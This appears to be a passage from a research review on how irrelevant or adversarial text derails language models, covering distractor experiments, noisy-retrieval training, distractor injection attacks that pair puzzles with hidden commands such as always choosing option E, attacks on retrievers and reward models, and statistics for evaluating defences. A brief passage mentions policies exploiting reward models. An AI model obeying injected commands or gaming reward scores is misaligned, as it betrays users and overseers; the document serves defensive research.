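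"Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context" tests models on maths word problems with an irrelevant sentence added. The researchers made 58,052 altered versions of 100 problems by filling in sentence templates. They varied whether the added sentence was on the problem's topic, whether it mentioned someone from the problem ("Jeanne's neighbor") and whether its number was similar in size to the problem's other numbers. They tested a sample of 4,000 versions, mainly on code-davinci-002, a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family.

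The model wasn't trained for the task. Its prompt contained one solved example in one of three styles. Chain-of-thought examples show the working, least-to-most examples first split the problem into smaller questions, and program examples solve the problem in Python. Shi and colleagues tried two defences within the prompt. They added an irrelevant sentence to the solved example ("Liz has 4 peaches", in a problem about apples) or told the model to feel free to ignore irrelevant information. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

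| Prompt style | Original problems | Irrelevant sentence, no defence | Distractor in the example | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 95.0 | 72.4 | 76.8 | 77.8 | 78.1 |
| Least to most | 94.0 | 77.5 | 80.7 | 80.6 | 82.8 |
| Program | 83.0 | 54.4 | 62.2 | 56.7 | 63.2 |

Together, the two defences closed between 25% and 32% of the gap. The drop without a defence may be slightly exaggerated, because the researchers chose problems that at least one prompting method had solved. Some of those solutions were probably lucky, and any change to the wording could have led to a wrong answer.

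Added sentences that resembled the problem lowered accuracy the most, as with AddSent. With the chain-of-thought prompt, accuracy was 63.1% when the added sentence was on topic and 80.7% when it was off topic. It was 68.3% when the sentence mentioned someone from the problem and 76.6% when it used a new name.

The solved example helped with distracting sentences unlike its own. Its distracting sentence, "Liz has 4 peaches", stays on topic and introduces a new name, but adding it also raised chain-of-thought accuracy by 2.0 points on off-topic sentences and by 5.3 points on sentences that reused a name. The benefit transferred across kinds of distractor, though on a small scale and from a single example.

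Sampling 20 answers and taking the most common one worked much better than either defence. It raised accuracy on the altered problems to 88.1% for chain-of-thought prompting and 93.4% for least-to-most prompting, without using any information about distractors. At least one of the 20 answers was correct for 99.7% of the problems, so the distractors often caused errors in some samples rather than a consistent misreading. Even with this vote, least-to-most prompting solved every tested version of only 45% of the original problems, though this is a strict standard because each problem had about 40 versions.

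Shi and colleagues also tried the instruction on football questions from DROP, whose long passages contain plenty of irrelevant detail. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 2.6 points. They didn't insert any distracting text into these passages, so the gain is in ordinary accuracy and doesn't show that the model would resist an attack on DROP.

Later work also trained models with distractors. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated arithmetic problems from graphs of the steps needed to solve them, which let them control exactly where the distractors went. They report that training with strong distractors improved performance on problems like those in training and on out-of-distribution ones. All the problems were synthetic, so even the out-of-distribution result does not show that the training would help with questions about real documents.

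### Training with irrelevant retrieved passages

Retrieved passages can mislead a model that would have answered correctly without them. When asked who plays Jason on *General Hospital*, Meta's Llama-2-13B correctly named Steve Burton. It answered incorrectly when the prompt included a passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor known for playing Cooper Barrett.

*Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) sets two conditions for robustness: relevant passages should improve a model's answers, and irrelevant ones shouldn't make them worse. The second condition compares the model's score when given an irrelevant passage with its score when given none. This baseline differs from the one used for AddSent, where the answer always remains in the passage.

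The undefended Llama-2-13B failed both conditions on some of the five datasets tested. Even the top result from Google lowered its accuracy on two of them, StrategyQA and Fermi, whose questions require unstated steps of reasoning. One such question is whether Arnold Schwarzenegger could deadlift an adult black rhinoceros. A random passage lowered accuracy sharply on all five datasets.

The first remedy added a filter without changing Llama itself. A separate, much smaller model judged whether the passage supported the proposed answer, and if it didn't, the system used the answer Llama had given without a passage. Retrieval then never reduced accuracy, but the filter also threw out many useful passages, so the gains from retrieval shrank.

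The second remedy was to fine-tune Llama on a mixture of good and bad passages:

1. Take questions with known answers from Natural Questions, 2WikiMQA and StrategyQA. The single-step questions from Natural Questions provided 1,000 examples, and about 500 questions from each of the other two provided roughly 1,500 examples each.
2. For questions that need several steps, have GPT-3 write out the intermediate questions and answers, and keep only those that pass a check.
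3. At each step, attach the top search result, a low-ranked result or a passage retrieved for some other question, with equal probability.
4. Train the model to give the correct answer whichever passage it receives.

Yoran and colleagues compared the model trained on the mixture with models fine-tuned on the same kind of questions, either with no passages or with only the top search result. With good search results, the model trained on the mixture did best on all three datasets. With random passages, it did about as well as the model trained without passages.

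The model must have learned to use some passages and disregard others, and it did so from relatively few examples. If it had met the second condition by ignoring everything it retrieved, it would not have gained from good passages.

The model may still have learned something quite narrow. Its training included random passages, and a passage retrieved for an unrelated question is much easier to ignore than a sentence built from the question's own words. The main comparison also uses the same three datasets that supplied the training questions. The result shows that language models can learn to ignore a familiar kind of irrelevant text, but not whether this ability transfers to other attacks or datasets.

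### Training on whichever passage is hardest

Fang, Bai and colleagues (2024) argued in *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training* that the fixed mixtures of passages used in earlier work, including that of Yoran and colleagues, may contain too many of one kind and too few of another. Their method, RAAT, chooses the passages that are hardest for the model at each point in training.

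They distinguish three kinds of unhelpful passage:

- **Relevant noise** is on the subject of the question but doesn't contain the answer.
- **Irrelevant noise** is a passage about something else.
- **Counterfactual noise** is on the subject but gives false information.

In their experiments, the prompt also contains a passage with the correct answer, so the set-up resembles AddSent more than Yoran and colleagues' random passages do. Adding noise lowered exact match by 0.2% to 13.43% across six models, including GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Llama 2. Irrelevant passages did comparatively little harm to the more capable models.

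For each training question, RAAT prepares four prompts, one with only the correct passage and three that add one kind of noise each. It measures the model's error, or loss, on all four, and uses the largest loss (Lₘₐₓ) and the smallest (Lₘᵢₙ) in its training objective:

L = w₁ [Lₘₐₓ + w₂ (Lₘₐₓ − Lₘᵢₙ)²] + w₃ L꜀ₗₛ

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are fixed in advance. The first term trains the model on whichever prompt it handles worst. The squared term penalises uneven performance across kinds of noise. This term would also shrink if the model got worse on its easiest prompt, so accuracy without noise has to be checked separately.

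The last term, L꜀ₗₛ, trains the model to classify which of the four kinds of prompt it has received. Models trained on AddSentDiverse may have succeeded only by learning to recognise distractors, whereas RAAT teaches this recognition deliberately. This is reasonable if the noise in use resembles the noise in training, but it gives no reason to expect protection against text that fits none of the four categories.

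Fang and colleagues report that RAAT significantly improved Llama-2-7B's F1 and exact-match scores under various noise conditions. They tested it on RAG-Bench, a benchmark they built from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQ. Its examples contain the same three kinds of noise, so the scores can't show whether the protection extends to other kinds.

The word "adaptive" in RAAT's name means that the method adapts the training to the model by choosing among four prepared prompts, not that the trained model was subjected to an adaptive attack.

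Counterfactual noise has the same validity problem as Rosenthal and colleagues' most damaging attack, because the prompt contains two conflicting answers. To choose between them, the model has to rely on memory or on signs of which source is more trustworthy.

Elaborate methods like these may matter less as models improve. *On the Diminishing Returns of Complex Robust RAG Training* (2025) examines this possibility, and the methods it describes include RAAT.

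### Puzzles joined to hidden commands

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, which gives a distractor more opportunity to take over. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, put an unrelated puzzle into the prompt to see whether the model would work on it instead of the user's question. They used five types of puzzle:

- random arithmetic
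- competition mathematics from the 2025 AIME, an American school contest
- competitive programming
- logic grids, in which clues determine who owns which pet
- sequences of brackets to be completed

Each puzzle came with a command, so the attack is part distractor and part inserted command. On multiple-choice questions, for example, the command in the hidden text was to choose option E whatever the question was. The researchers also tested commands without puzzles, which lets readers estimate how much the puzzles added. The table gives accuracy on MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions on general knowledge.

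| Model | No attack | Arithmetic | AIME | Programming | Logic | Brackets | Command without a puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.0 | 89.9 | 88.2 | 87.2 | 84.9 | 87.6 | 88.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 | below 1 | below 1 | below 1 | below 1 | below 1 | below 1 |
| DeepSeek-Llama-8B | 63.2 | 49.4 | 45.2 | 17.1 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 50.4 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 80.3 | 16.8 | 17.8 | 23.1 | 8.6 | 7.9 | 15.3 |
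| Qwen-3-8B | 84.0 | below 1 | 3.5 | 12.8 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-mini | 74.9 | 2.8 | 11.3 | 13.3 | 15.1 | 10.3 | 13.1 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost between 9 and 14 points, while DeepSeek-R1 answered almost every question wrong. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

Zhang and colleagues noticed that easy puzzles often did as much damage as hard ones. They suggest that the presence of reasoning text destabilises the models. The last column suggests a simpler explanation for MMLU-Redux, which is that five of the six models were mostly obeying the command, since it did about as much damage without a puzzle. The exception is DeepSeek-Llama-8B, whose score fell to 17.1 with programming puzzles, compared with 50.4 for the command alone.

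The puzzles made more difference on a test of whether models call software tools correctly. Qwen-3-8B scored 55.6 without an attack and 55.4 with a plain command, but between 36.3 and 49.2 when the command came with a puzzle. This is better evidence of distraction, because the command alone had almost no effect.

The drop in accuracy also depended on where the distracting text was inserted, averaging 60.4% at the end of the prompt, 52.5% in the middle and 48.7% at the start.

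To build the defence, Zhang and colleagues inserted puzzles into prompts from Tulu-3, a public collection of training prompts, choosing the type and position at random. Several reasoning models answered these prompts, and a filter kept answers that were correct and undistracted. The researchers fine-tuned four smaller models on about 5,100 of these answers, then used 1,500 pairs of answers to train them to prefer good answers to distracted ones. Fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the improvement, while preference training alone changed most scores by less than two points.

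The next table shows the results for Qwen-3-8B, averaged over the AIME, programming and logic puzzles.

| Test | Ordinary, before | Ordinary, after | Attacked, before | Attacked, after | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (knowledge) | 84.0 | 82.1 | 4.5 | 57.8 | 67% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 94.4 | 93.2 | 28.3 | 76.0 | 72% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 85.0 | 85.6 | 37.1 | 46.8 | 20% |
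| BFCL (calling tools) | 55.6 | 53.4 | 31.5 | 51.1 | 81% |
| JudgeLM (comparing two answers) | 71.2 | 69.2 | 5.8 | 57.3 | 79% |

The gains were large on four of the five tests, and ordinary accuracy fell by at most about two points. Qwen-3-4B and Phi-4-reasoning-mini also regained about 70% of what they had lost on MMLU-Redux. DeepSeek-Llama-8B regained only 27% there, and its score under attack on JudgeLM fell from 5.2 to 3.2.

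Two figures in the paper need correcting. It gives DeepSeek-Llama-8B a score of 56.6 on IFEval after the defence, a gain of 39.9 points, but 56.6 is the sum of the model's scores with the three types of puzzle (16.5, 18.1 and 22.0). Their average is 18.9, a gain of about 2 points. The conclusion also describes a rise in Qwen-3-8B's "AIME score" from 4.9% to 57.8%, but 57.8 is its average on MMLU-Redux over all three types of puzzle.

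The defence worked on new datasets, in that the training prompts came from Tulu-3 rather than the five tests. It was not tested on a new type of distractor, because the test used three of the five types in the training data. The test distractors were always in the middle of the prompt, and the training data covered every position.

The individual puzzles may not have been new either. The 2025 AIME has only 30 problems, so if the training and test distractors came from the same pool, the model had probably seen many of the test puzzles in training. The prompts for all five types also begin with "Before evaluating the answers" and instruct the model to finish the puzzle before continuing the evaluation. A model could learn to skip whatever follows those words, much as BiDAF apparently learned to ignore the last sentence. Rewording the request, or leaving one type of puzzle out of training,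 would show how much of the gain depends on such cues.

### Retrievers, rerankers and reward models

Other models choose the retrieved passages that a language model reads. A retriever turns the query and each passage into vectors and looks for the closest matches. A reranker then reads the query together with each of the best candidates and ranks them. Reward models do a related job in training by scoring a language model's responses so that it can learn to produce better ones.

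Each of these models gives a text a single score instead of selecting an answer, so a distractor can do harm by changing the score, without supplying a fake answer. The single score also makes failure easy to define, because a good text should outscore a bad one. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) used this shared feature to test the same attacks and defences on all three kinds of model.

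They inserted two kinds of text. In sentence injection, they added an unrelated sentence from a web page or Wikipedia to a good passage or response, and the attack succeeded if the score rose at all. In query injection, they copied the query into an irrelevant passage, and the attack succeeded if that passage then ranked first. Query injection exploits word overlap alone, since the added text only repeats the query.

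The other attacks edited existing words. Rudimentary edits swap, repeat or delete letters and words. HotFlip uses the model's gradients to choose replacement words, and MLM swaps use a language model to choose replacements that sound natural. All three attacks were adaptive and searched extensively, running for up to 512 steps against the model under test with 256 candidates at each step.

The defences mostly mirrored the attacks. For letter and word edits, HotFlip swaps and inserted sentences, training added a penalty whenever an altered text x′ scored higher than the original x:

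penalty = max(0, s(x′) − s(x))²

The penalty for injected queries applied when an irrelevant passage containing the query scored higher than a relevant one. Another defence used small shifts in word vectors (PGD), and a third used paraphrases.

Tamber and colleagues trained each model at several strengths of each defence and calculated the rank correlation between strength and robustness. A value of 1 would mean that robustness always rose with strength. The table reverses the paper's signs for the injection attacks, so that a positive number always means better protection.

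| Model | Training | Against rudimentary edits | Against HotFlip swaps | Against MLM swaps | Against sentence injection | Against query injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | Rudimentary | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Retriever | HotFlip | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Retriever | PGD | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| Retriever | Injection | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
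| Retriever | Paraphrase | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Reranker | Rudimentary | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.53 | −0.32 | −0.03 |
| Reranker | HotFlip | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.27 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Reranker | PGD | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.17 | −0.20 |
| Reranker | Injection | −0.20 | −0.06 | 0.03 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Reranker | Paraphrase | −0.18 | −0.24 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Reward model | Rudimentary | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.17 | not tested |
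| Reward model | HotFlip | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.28 | not tested |
| Reward model | PGD | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.17 | −0.07 | not tested |
| Reward model | Injection | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.42 | not tested |
| Reward model | Paraphrase | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.03 | not tested |

Training on one kind of word edit usually helped against the other kinds. It did not reliably help against inserted text, and rerankers became slightly more vulnerable to added sentences. Training on inserted text protected against inserted text. It did little to protect retrievers and rerankers against word edits, but it made reward models clearly harder to attack that way.

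The success rates of the injection attacks at medium training strength give a better idea of the effect's size than the correlation, which shows only how consistent the effect is.

| Training | Retriever, sentence | Retriever, query | Reranker, sentence | Reranker, query | Reward model, sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 31.2% | 4.31% | 21.1% | 3.08% | 2.33% |
| Rudimentary | 29.5% | 3.48% | 23.0% | 3.05% | 1.79% |
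| HotFlip | 30.2% | 3.74% | 21.8% | 2.96% | 2.04% |
| PGD | 28.2% | 3.99% | 20.1% | 3.29% | 1.99% |
| Injection | 10.2% | 1.70% | 0.20% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All four combined | 10.4% | 1.28% | 0.32% | 0.03% | 0.03% |

For the retriever, PGD training lowered the success rate of sentence injection only from 31.2% to 28.2%, even though the correlation between PGD training and sentence injection was 0.58. Injection training lowered the success rate to 10.2%.

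The test sentences were new but unrelated in the same way as those in training, and injection training also included copied queries. These low rates therefore show protection against familiar kinds of insertion. Nobody tested the models on a passage altered in the style of AddSent, keeping the query's words but changing one name.

The combined defence was trained on every attack except MLM swaps. Against the reward model, these swaps needed an average of 83 steps instead of 49, but still succeeded 97.0% of the time. They also needed more steps against the retriever and reranker, but still succeeded in more than 90% of cases. With a smaller search budget, these models would have looked much safer.

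The combined defence did help against a different kind of adversary, a language model learning from a reward model, which tends to exploit whatever earns high scores. Tamber and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with defended and undefended reward models, then had another model compare the responses. With the weaker of two limits on how far training could change the model, the judge preferred the responses from defended training in about 46% of comparisons and those from undefended training in about 43%, a statistically significant but small difference.

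These results agree with those of Liu and colleagues on BERT-era reading models, where a defence mainly protected against text resembling its training examples. The agreement is more persuasive because the models and the task are quite different. But keeping a model's score steady when a random sentence is added is much easier than getting the model to find the right answer next to a plausible wrong one.

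### False claims and factuality filters

A system can also check a language model's answer after it has been written. One such method, the conformal factuality filter, splits the answer into separate claims, scores each claim and deletes those that score below a threshold. The threshold comes from a calibration set of answers whose claims are already labelled true or false. If the target is 90%, the filter sets the threshold high enough that, in about 90% of the calibration answers, every remaining claim is true. For a permitted error rate α, this gives a guarantee about new answers:

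P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds only if new answers resemble the calibration answers statistically. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when they don't by replacing 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in a model's answers with false ones. Another model, GPT-5-nano, wrote the false claims and kept only those it judged to be mistakes it could have made itself.

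Chen and colleagues call these false claims distractors, although they were in the answer rather than the passage. The experiment imitates what a misled model might write and tests whether the filter would catch it.

In tests on short biographies, with Qwen3-4B scoring the claims, the share of answers containing only true claims after filtering often fell well below the target, and it fell further as the number of false claims grew. Setting a very strict target helped somewhat, but the filter then deleted many true claims too.

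The researchers next added false claims to the calibration set, which is roughly the filter's equivalent of adversarial training. With 25% false claims in the test answers, calibrating with 10% false claims left the filter far below its target, while calibrating with 25% or more brought it back up. Part of this recovery came from an increase in empty answers, which count as factual because they contain no false claims.

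Calibration is a weaker remedy than training. It only moves the threshold, and the scores separate true claims from false ones no better than before. It also depends on guessing in advance how common false claims will be.

The reference text in this study was always accurate, so the experiment did not test the case closest to an insertion attack. Some of these filters score a claim by checking whether the reference text supports it. If someone had inserted a false sentence into that text, the model might have repeated it and the filter might then have approved it.

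## What an experiment must show to establish transfer

No single study described so far can settle whether training on varied distractors makes a model rely less on superficial cues. Each leaves another explanation open, such as extra training, a familiar attack or a lucky run. A better experiment would need eight elements, each preventing a particular false conclusion.

| Element | False conclusion it prevents |
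|---|---|
| A control trained on the same amount of ordinary data | Distractors made the model more robust, when any extra training would have done so |
| A control trained on one undiversified attack | Variety helped, when any distractors would have |
| Attack families left out of training | The model resists inserted text in general, when it has learned to spot one kind |
| Datasets left out of training and tuning | Protection carries over to new text, when it depends on SQuAD's style or on tuning for the target |
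| Adaptive attacks | The weakness has gone, when only the old distractors have stopped working |
| Human checks of attacked passages | The distractor misled the model, when it had changed the right answer |
| Ordinary accuracy | The model withstands attacks better, when it only has less accuracy to lose |
| Several training runs | The method works, when one run happened to go well |

### Training the models

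To test AddSentDiverse as a defence for models trained on SQuAD, researchers would set aside a fifth of the training questions and give the rest, unaltered, to three groups of models. The control group would also get the set-aside questions unaltered. The AddSent group would get them with a distractor at the end of each passage, containing a fake answer from the fixed list, and the AddSentDiverse group would get them with varied distractors. Every model would then learn from the same questions and answers, and only the distractors would differ.

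The AddSent group also checks whether the new tests are sensitive enough. Models trained this way have failed before when the distractor moved to the front of the passage, and sufficiently sensitive tests should detect that weakness. Comparing two runs of the same recipe checks for false positives, since any difference between them must be noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method for comparing models that includes both checks, using positive controls with known effects and a null test on two samples of the same model.

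Each group needs several runs with different random seeds, because scores on unfamiliar data can vary much more than scores on familiar data. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) trained language models on 128 examples of natural language inference and tested them on seven other datasets. For the largest model from Meta's OPT family, trained on the SNLI dataset, the spread over three runs was 0.1 points on SNLI but 5.6 on HANS, a dataset built to expose reliance on superficial cues. Training on so few examples probably makes the spread larger than it would be with all of SQuAD.

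The extra runs take little time for small models. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh trained ELECTRA-base on about 13,000 examples in under 15 minutes on one graphics processor. At that rate, a run on the roughly 87,600 questions in SQuAD's training set would take less than two hours, and five runs for each of the three groups would take about a day.

### A grid of attacks and datasets

The researchers would then test every model on each combination of attack and dataset.

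| Inserted text | SQuAD, new articles | NewsQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
| Sentence built from the question (AddSentDiverse) | Familiar attack and dataset | Transfer across datasets | Transfer across datasets |
| Sentence built from the answer sentence (AddNegAns) | Transfer across attacks | Both kinds of transfer | Both kinds of transfer |
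| Words found by a search (AddAny) | Transfer across attacks | Both kinds of transfer | Both kinds of transfer |
| Phrase that fits only the type of answer (universal triggers) | Transfer across attacks | Both kinds of transfer | Both kinds of transfer |

The attack families differ in what the attacker starts from. Moving AddSent's distractor to the front of the passage is a useful variant, but it belongs to the same family. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) warn in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide written mainly for image recognition, that testing with many nearly identical attacks is of little use. They also warn that testing only with the attack used in training is likely to overestimate robustness.

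One left-out family might happen to be easy. The researchers can guard against this by leaving out each family in turn, training on the others and testing on the one left out.

An experiment also needs several unfamiliar datasets, because results on one may not hold on another. In Boglioni and colleagues' experiment, an OPT model scored 86.0% on one unfamiliar dataset and 49.7% on another, where guessing would score 50%. They also tested whether a model that did unusually well on one unfamiliar dataset, given its score on familiar data, did unusually well on the others too. The correlation was positive for some pairs of datasets and negative for others, and the same pair could give opposite results with different models. They studied only natural language inference, so reading comprehension may be more consistent, but a gain on NewsQA still can't be assumed to imply one on Natural Questions.

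Even a gain on every dataset wouldn't show that a model had stopped using a cue. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) reports cases in question answering where scores on unfamiliar datasets were largely independent of reliance on misleading features. The cue may also work on the new datasets. Researchers should therefore split the ordinary questions in each dataset into those where the sentence most like the question contains the answer and those where it doesn't.

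#### Attacking the finished models

For AddAny and universal triggers, the researchers would run a new search against every model, including the controls, using the same number of queries for each. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the length of a search to see whether it succeeds more often. If it does, the original search was too short.

An adaptive attack involves more than rerunning an old search. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines it as an attack built after the defence is complete, by someone who knows how the defence works. An attacker who knew that AddSentDiverse's fake answers often don't fit the passage could take a fake answer from the passage itself and have a person rewrite the distractor in the passage's style. If the defenders then changed their training in response, they would need a new attack to test the result, just as they would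 need new test questions after tuning a model on the old ones.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) applies this approach to thirteen published defences. For each one, the researchers looked for reasons it might still fail and designed attacks to exploit them. They argue that a convincing claim of robustness needs a strong adaptive test, not that the techniques are worthless.

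#### Checking the attacked passages

People who don't know the intended answers should read a sample of attacked passages from every cell of the grid and answer the questions, because a distractor that is harmless in a short Wikipedia paragraph may be a valid answer to a vaguer question about a news story. The researchers should remove bad examples before scoring any model, so that they can't favour their own defence.

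The sample checked for contradictions has to be reasonably large. Jia and Liang found none in 100 AddAny passages, but if 3% of all such passages contained contradictions, a random sample of 100 would still miss them all about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A 3% rate would hardly matter if a defence closed half of a 40-point gap, but it could matter for a gain of two or three points.

### Patterns that would separate the explanations

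The next table compares the AddSentDiverse group with the control group under three explanations of what the training did. "Higher" and "lower" refer to the AddSentDiverse group's scores.

| Test | It relies less on word matching | It recognises familiar distractors | It reads better in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions where word matching works | Same or slightly lower | Same | Same or higher |
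| Ordinary questions where word matching fails | Higher | Same | Higher |
| AddSentDiverse, on any dataset | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Left-out attacks that exploit word matching | Higher | Same | Higher |
| Left-out attacks that exploit only the answer's type | Same | Same | Higher |
| Correct answer sentence rewritten by AddSent's rules | Same | Lower | Same or higher |

The familiar attack can't separate the explanations, and AddAny isn't decisive either, because skipping text overloaded with question words would also protect against it.

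The best evidence that the training had stopped the model from relying on word matching would be a gain on ordinary questions where word matching fails. A small loss where word matching works would fit the same explanation, because a model that stops using a useful cue should sometimes do worse. If the model rejected true answers rewritten in AddSent's style, that would instead suggest that it was recognising distractors by their familiar wording.

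The most ambitious claim, that the training improves reading in general, needs the widest range of evidence. The AddSentDiverse group would have to improve on every dataset, both on ordinary questions and on attacks that have little to do with word matching. Gains only on SQuAD would suggest that the model had learned something about SQuAD's short paragraphs or its style of question.

To show that the variety of the distractors helped, an experiment must also find that the AddSentDiverse group beats the AddSent group on the left-out attacks. If both groups do equally well on those attacks, the variety added nothing there.

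Real results will probably mix these patterns, so the size of each effect matters as well as its direction. The share of the gap closed is a good measure for a cell only when the attack does substantial harm. If the control loses three points under attack, a gain of one and a half points closes half the gap but could easily be noise.

### How large a difference has to be

A test score is an estimate based on a sample of questions. If a model answers a proportion p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

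SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 1,000 questions and 80% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) = 0.0126, or about 1.3 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, about 2.5 points here, so it runs from 77.5% to 82.5%. This formula suits exact match, where each answer is right or wrong. For F1, the measured variance of the scores must replace p(1 − p).

#### Comparing two models on the same questions

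Suppose an undefended model scores 80% on 1,000 questions and a defended model scores 83% on the same questions. Treating the two scores as separate samples gives a difference of 3 points with a 95% interval of 3.4 points on each side, so the defence may have had no effect. But this interval is too wide, because the calculation ignores that many questions are easy or hard for both models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends taking the difference between the models' scores on each question and calculating the standard error from those differences.

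In an invented example, both models answer 770 questions correctly and both get 140 wrong. The defended model alone is right on 60, and the undefended model alone is right on 30. The difference d is therefore 1 on 60 questions, −1 on 30 and 0 on the rest. Its average is 0.03 and its variance is 0.09 − 0.03² = 0.0891, so

SE = √(0.0891 / 1,000) = 0.0094

The interval is now 3 points plus or minus 1.9, which excludes zero.

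The same approach works for the question that matters most, which is whether an attack costs the defended model less. For each question, let f and g be the undefended and defended models' scores:

d = (g attacked − f attacked) − (g ordinary − f ordinary)

The average of d is the reduction in the loss, and its standard error comes from the spread of d across questions.

Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference at the 5% significance level, with a plausible variance of 1/9 for the paired differences, a test needs

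n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1/9) / 0.03² ≈ 969

independent questions. Each cell of the grid therefore needs about 1,000 questions to detect differences of that size, and more if the questions are related.

#### Several versions of one question

AddSent can produce up to five distractors for a question, so 1,000 questions could yield 5,000 attacked passages. These passages are not independent, because the five versions for each question share the question, the correct answer and nearly all of the passage, and a model that gets one version right will often get the others right too. Treating them as independent would shrink the 95% confidence interval for a score of 80% from 2.5 points on each side to 1.1. If the model always got all five versions right or all five wrong, the extra 4,000 passages would add no information and the interval should stay at 2.5 points.

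Most cases fall between these extremes. If each question has m versions and the scores on any two of them have correlation r, the variance of the average is larger than the simple formula suggests by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)r

With five versions and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3 and the correct interval is about 1.9 points on each side.

Different questions about the same passage are related too. Miller names SQuAD among the datasets with this problem and recommends treating each passage as a cluster. The standard error of the paired difference then becomes

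SE = (1/n) √( Σ over passages of (Σ within the passage of (d − d̄))² )

where d̄ is the average difference and n is the total number of scores. Errors that run in the same direction within a passage add up before the squaring, which widens the interval. The effect can be large. In Miller's tests of real models, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the simple one on DROP, which has many questions per passage. It was 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which repeats each arithmetic problem in many languages.

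*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* similarly resamples whole questions instead of single paraphrases of them. It also cites a 2026 finding that the standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for paired and clustered comparisons of this kind.

Scoring only the worst version of each question, as AddSent does, leaves one score per question, so the results no longer include dependent scores from versions of the same question. However, the failure rate then depends on the number of versions. If a model failed on each version independently 10% of the time, it would fail on at least one of five 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). Two attacks are comparable on this measure only if they use the same number of versions per question.

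#### Training runs, ordinary accuracy and many comparisons

These intervals describe only the models tested, and more test questions won't reduce the variation between training runs. If the standard deviation between runs were 2 points, that variation alone would give the difference between two single runs a standard error of 2.8 points. With five runs per group, the standard error of the difference between the group averages would be about 1.3 points.

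To claim that a defence doesn't reduce accuracy on ordinary text, researchers should decide beforehand how large a drop they would accept, say 1 point, and show that the confidence interval rules out a larger one. A statistically insignificant drop is not enough, because a small or noisy test can miss a real one.

The grid's twelve cells with inserted text also create many chances for a false positive. If a defence had no effect and the cells were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 46% (1 − 0.95¹²). The researchers should therefore name their main comparison in advance and correct the rest for the number of tests.

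### The ELECTRA study of January 2026

Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh studied a question close to the one this design addresses. They trained ELECTRA-base on AddSent examples and then on a more varied mixture.

| Training data | AddSent, exact match | Ordinary SQuAD, exact match |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD alone | 68.90 | 85.46 |
| SQuAD and AddSent examples | 88.43 | 89.97 |
| SQuAD, AddSent examples and four other distractor types | 86.12 | 87.92 |

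They conclude that the AddSent examples provide enough signal "without dilution from additional attack types" and advise practitioners to prioritise larger models over more varied data. The scores don't support this advice. Variety is supposed to help with attacks that the narrower training doesn't cover, and they tested only AddSent, the attack used to create the training examples. In Wang and Bansal's experiment, AddSentDiverse training also looked slightly worse than ordinary AddSent training on AddSent, but it did far better when the distractor's position and fake answers changed.

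The lower score on AddSent therefore doesn't establish whether the model is better, worse or no different against other attacks. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh leave such tests to future work and suggest AddOneSent, AdversarialQA and SQuAD 2.0. AddOneSent would add the least new evidence because it uses the same sentences as AddSent.

The comparison also changed both the number of attacked examples and the number of kinds. The second mixture added 715 examples to the original 1,779, an increase of 40%. Replacing some of the originals with new examples would have kept the total constant.

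The new distractors may have been easy to spot, too. The published examples include "Some might argue it was 1887, though this is debated" and "Contrary to popular belief, 1887 is not the correct answer." A model could learn to skip sentences that open this way.

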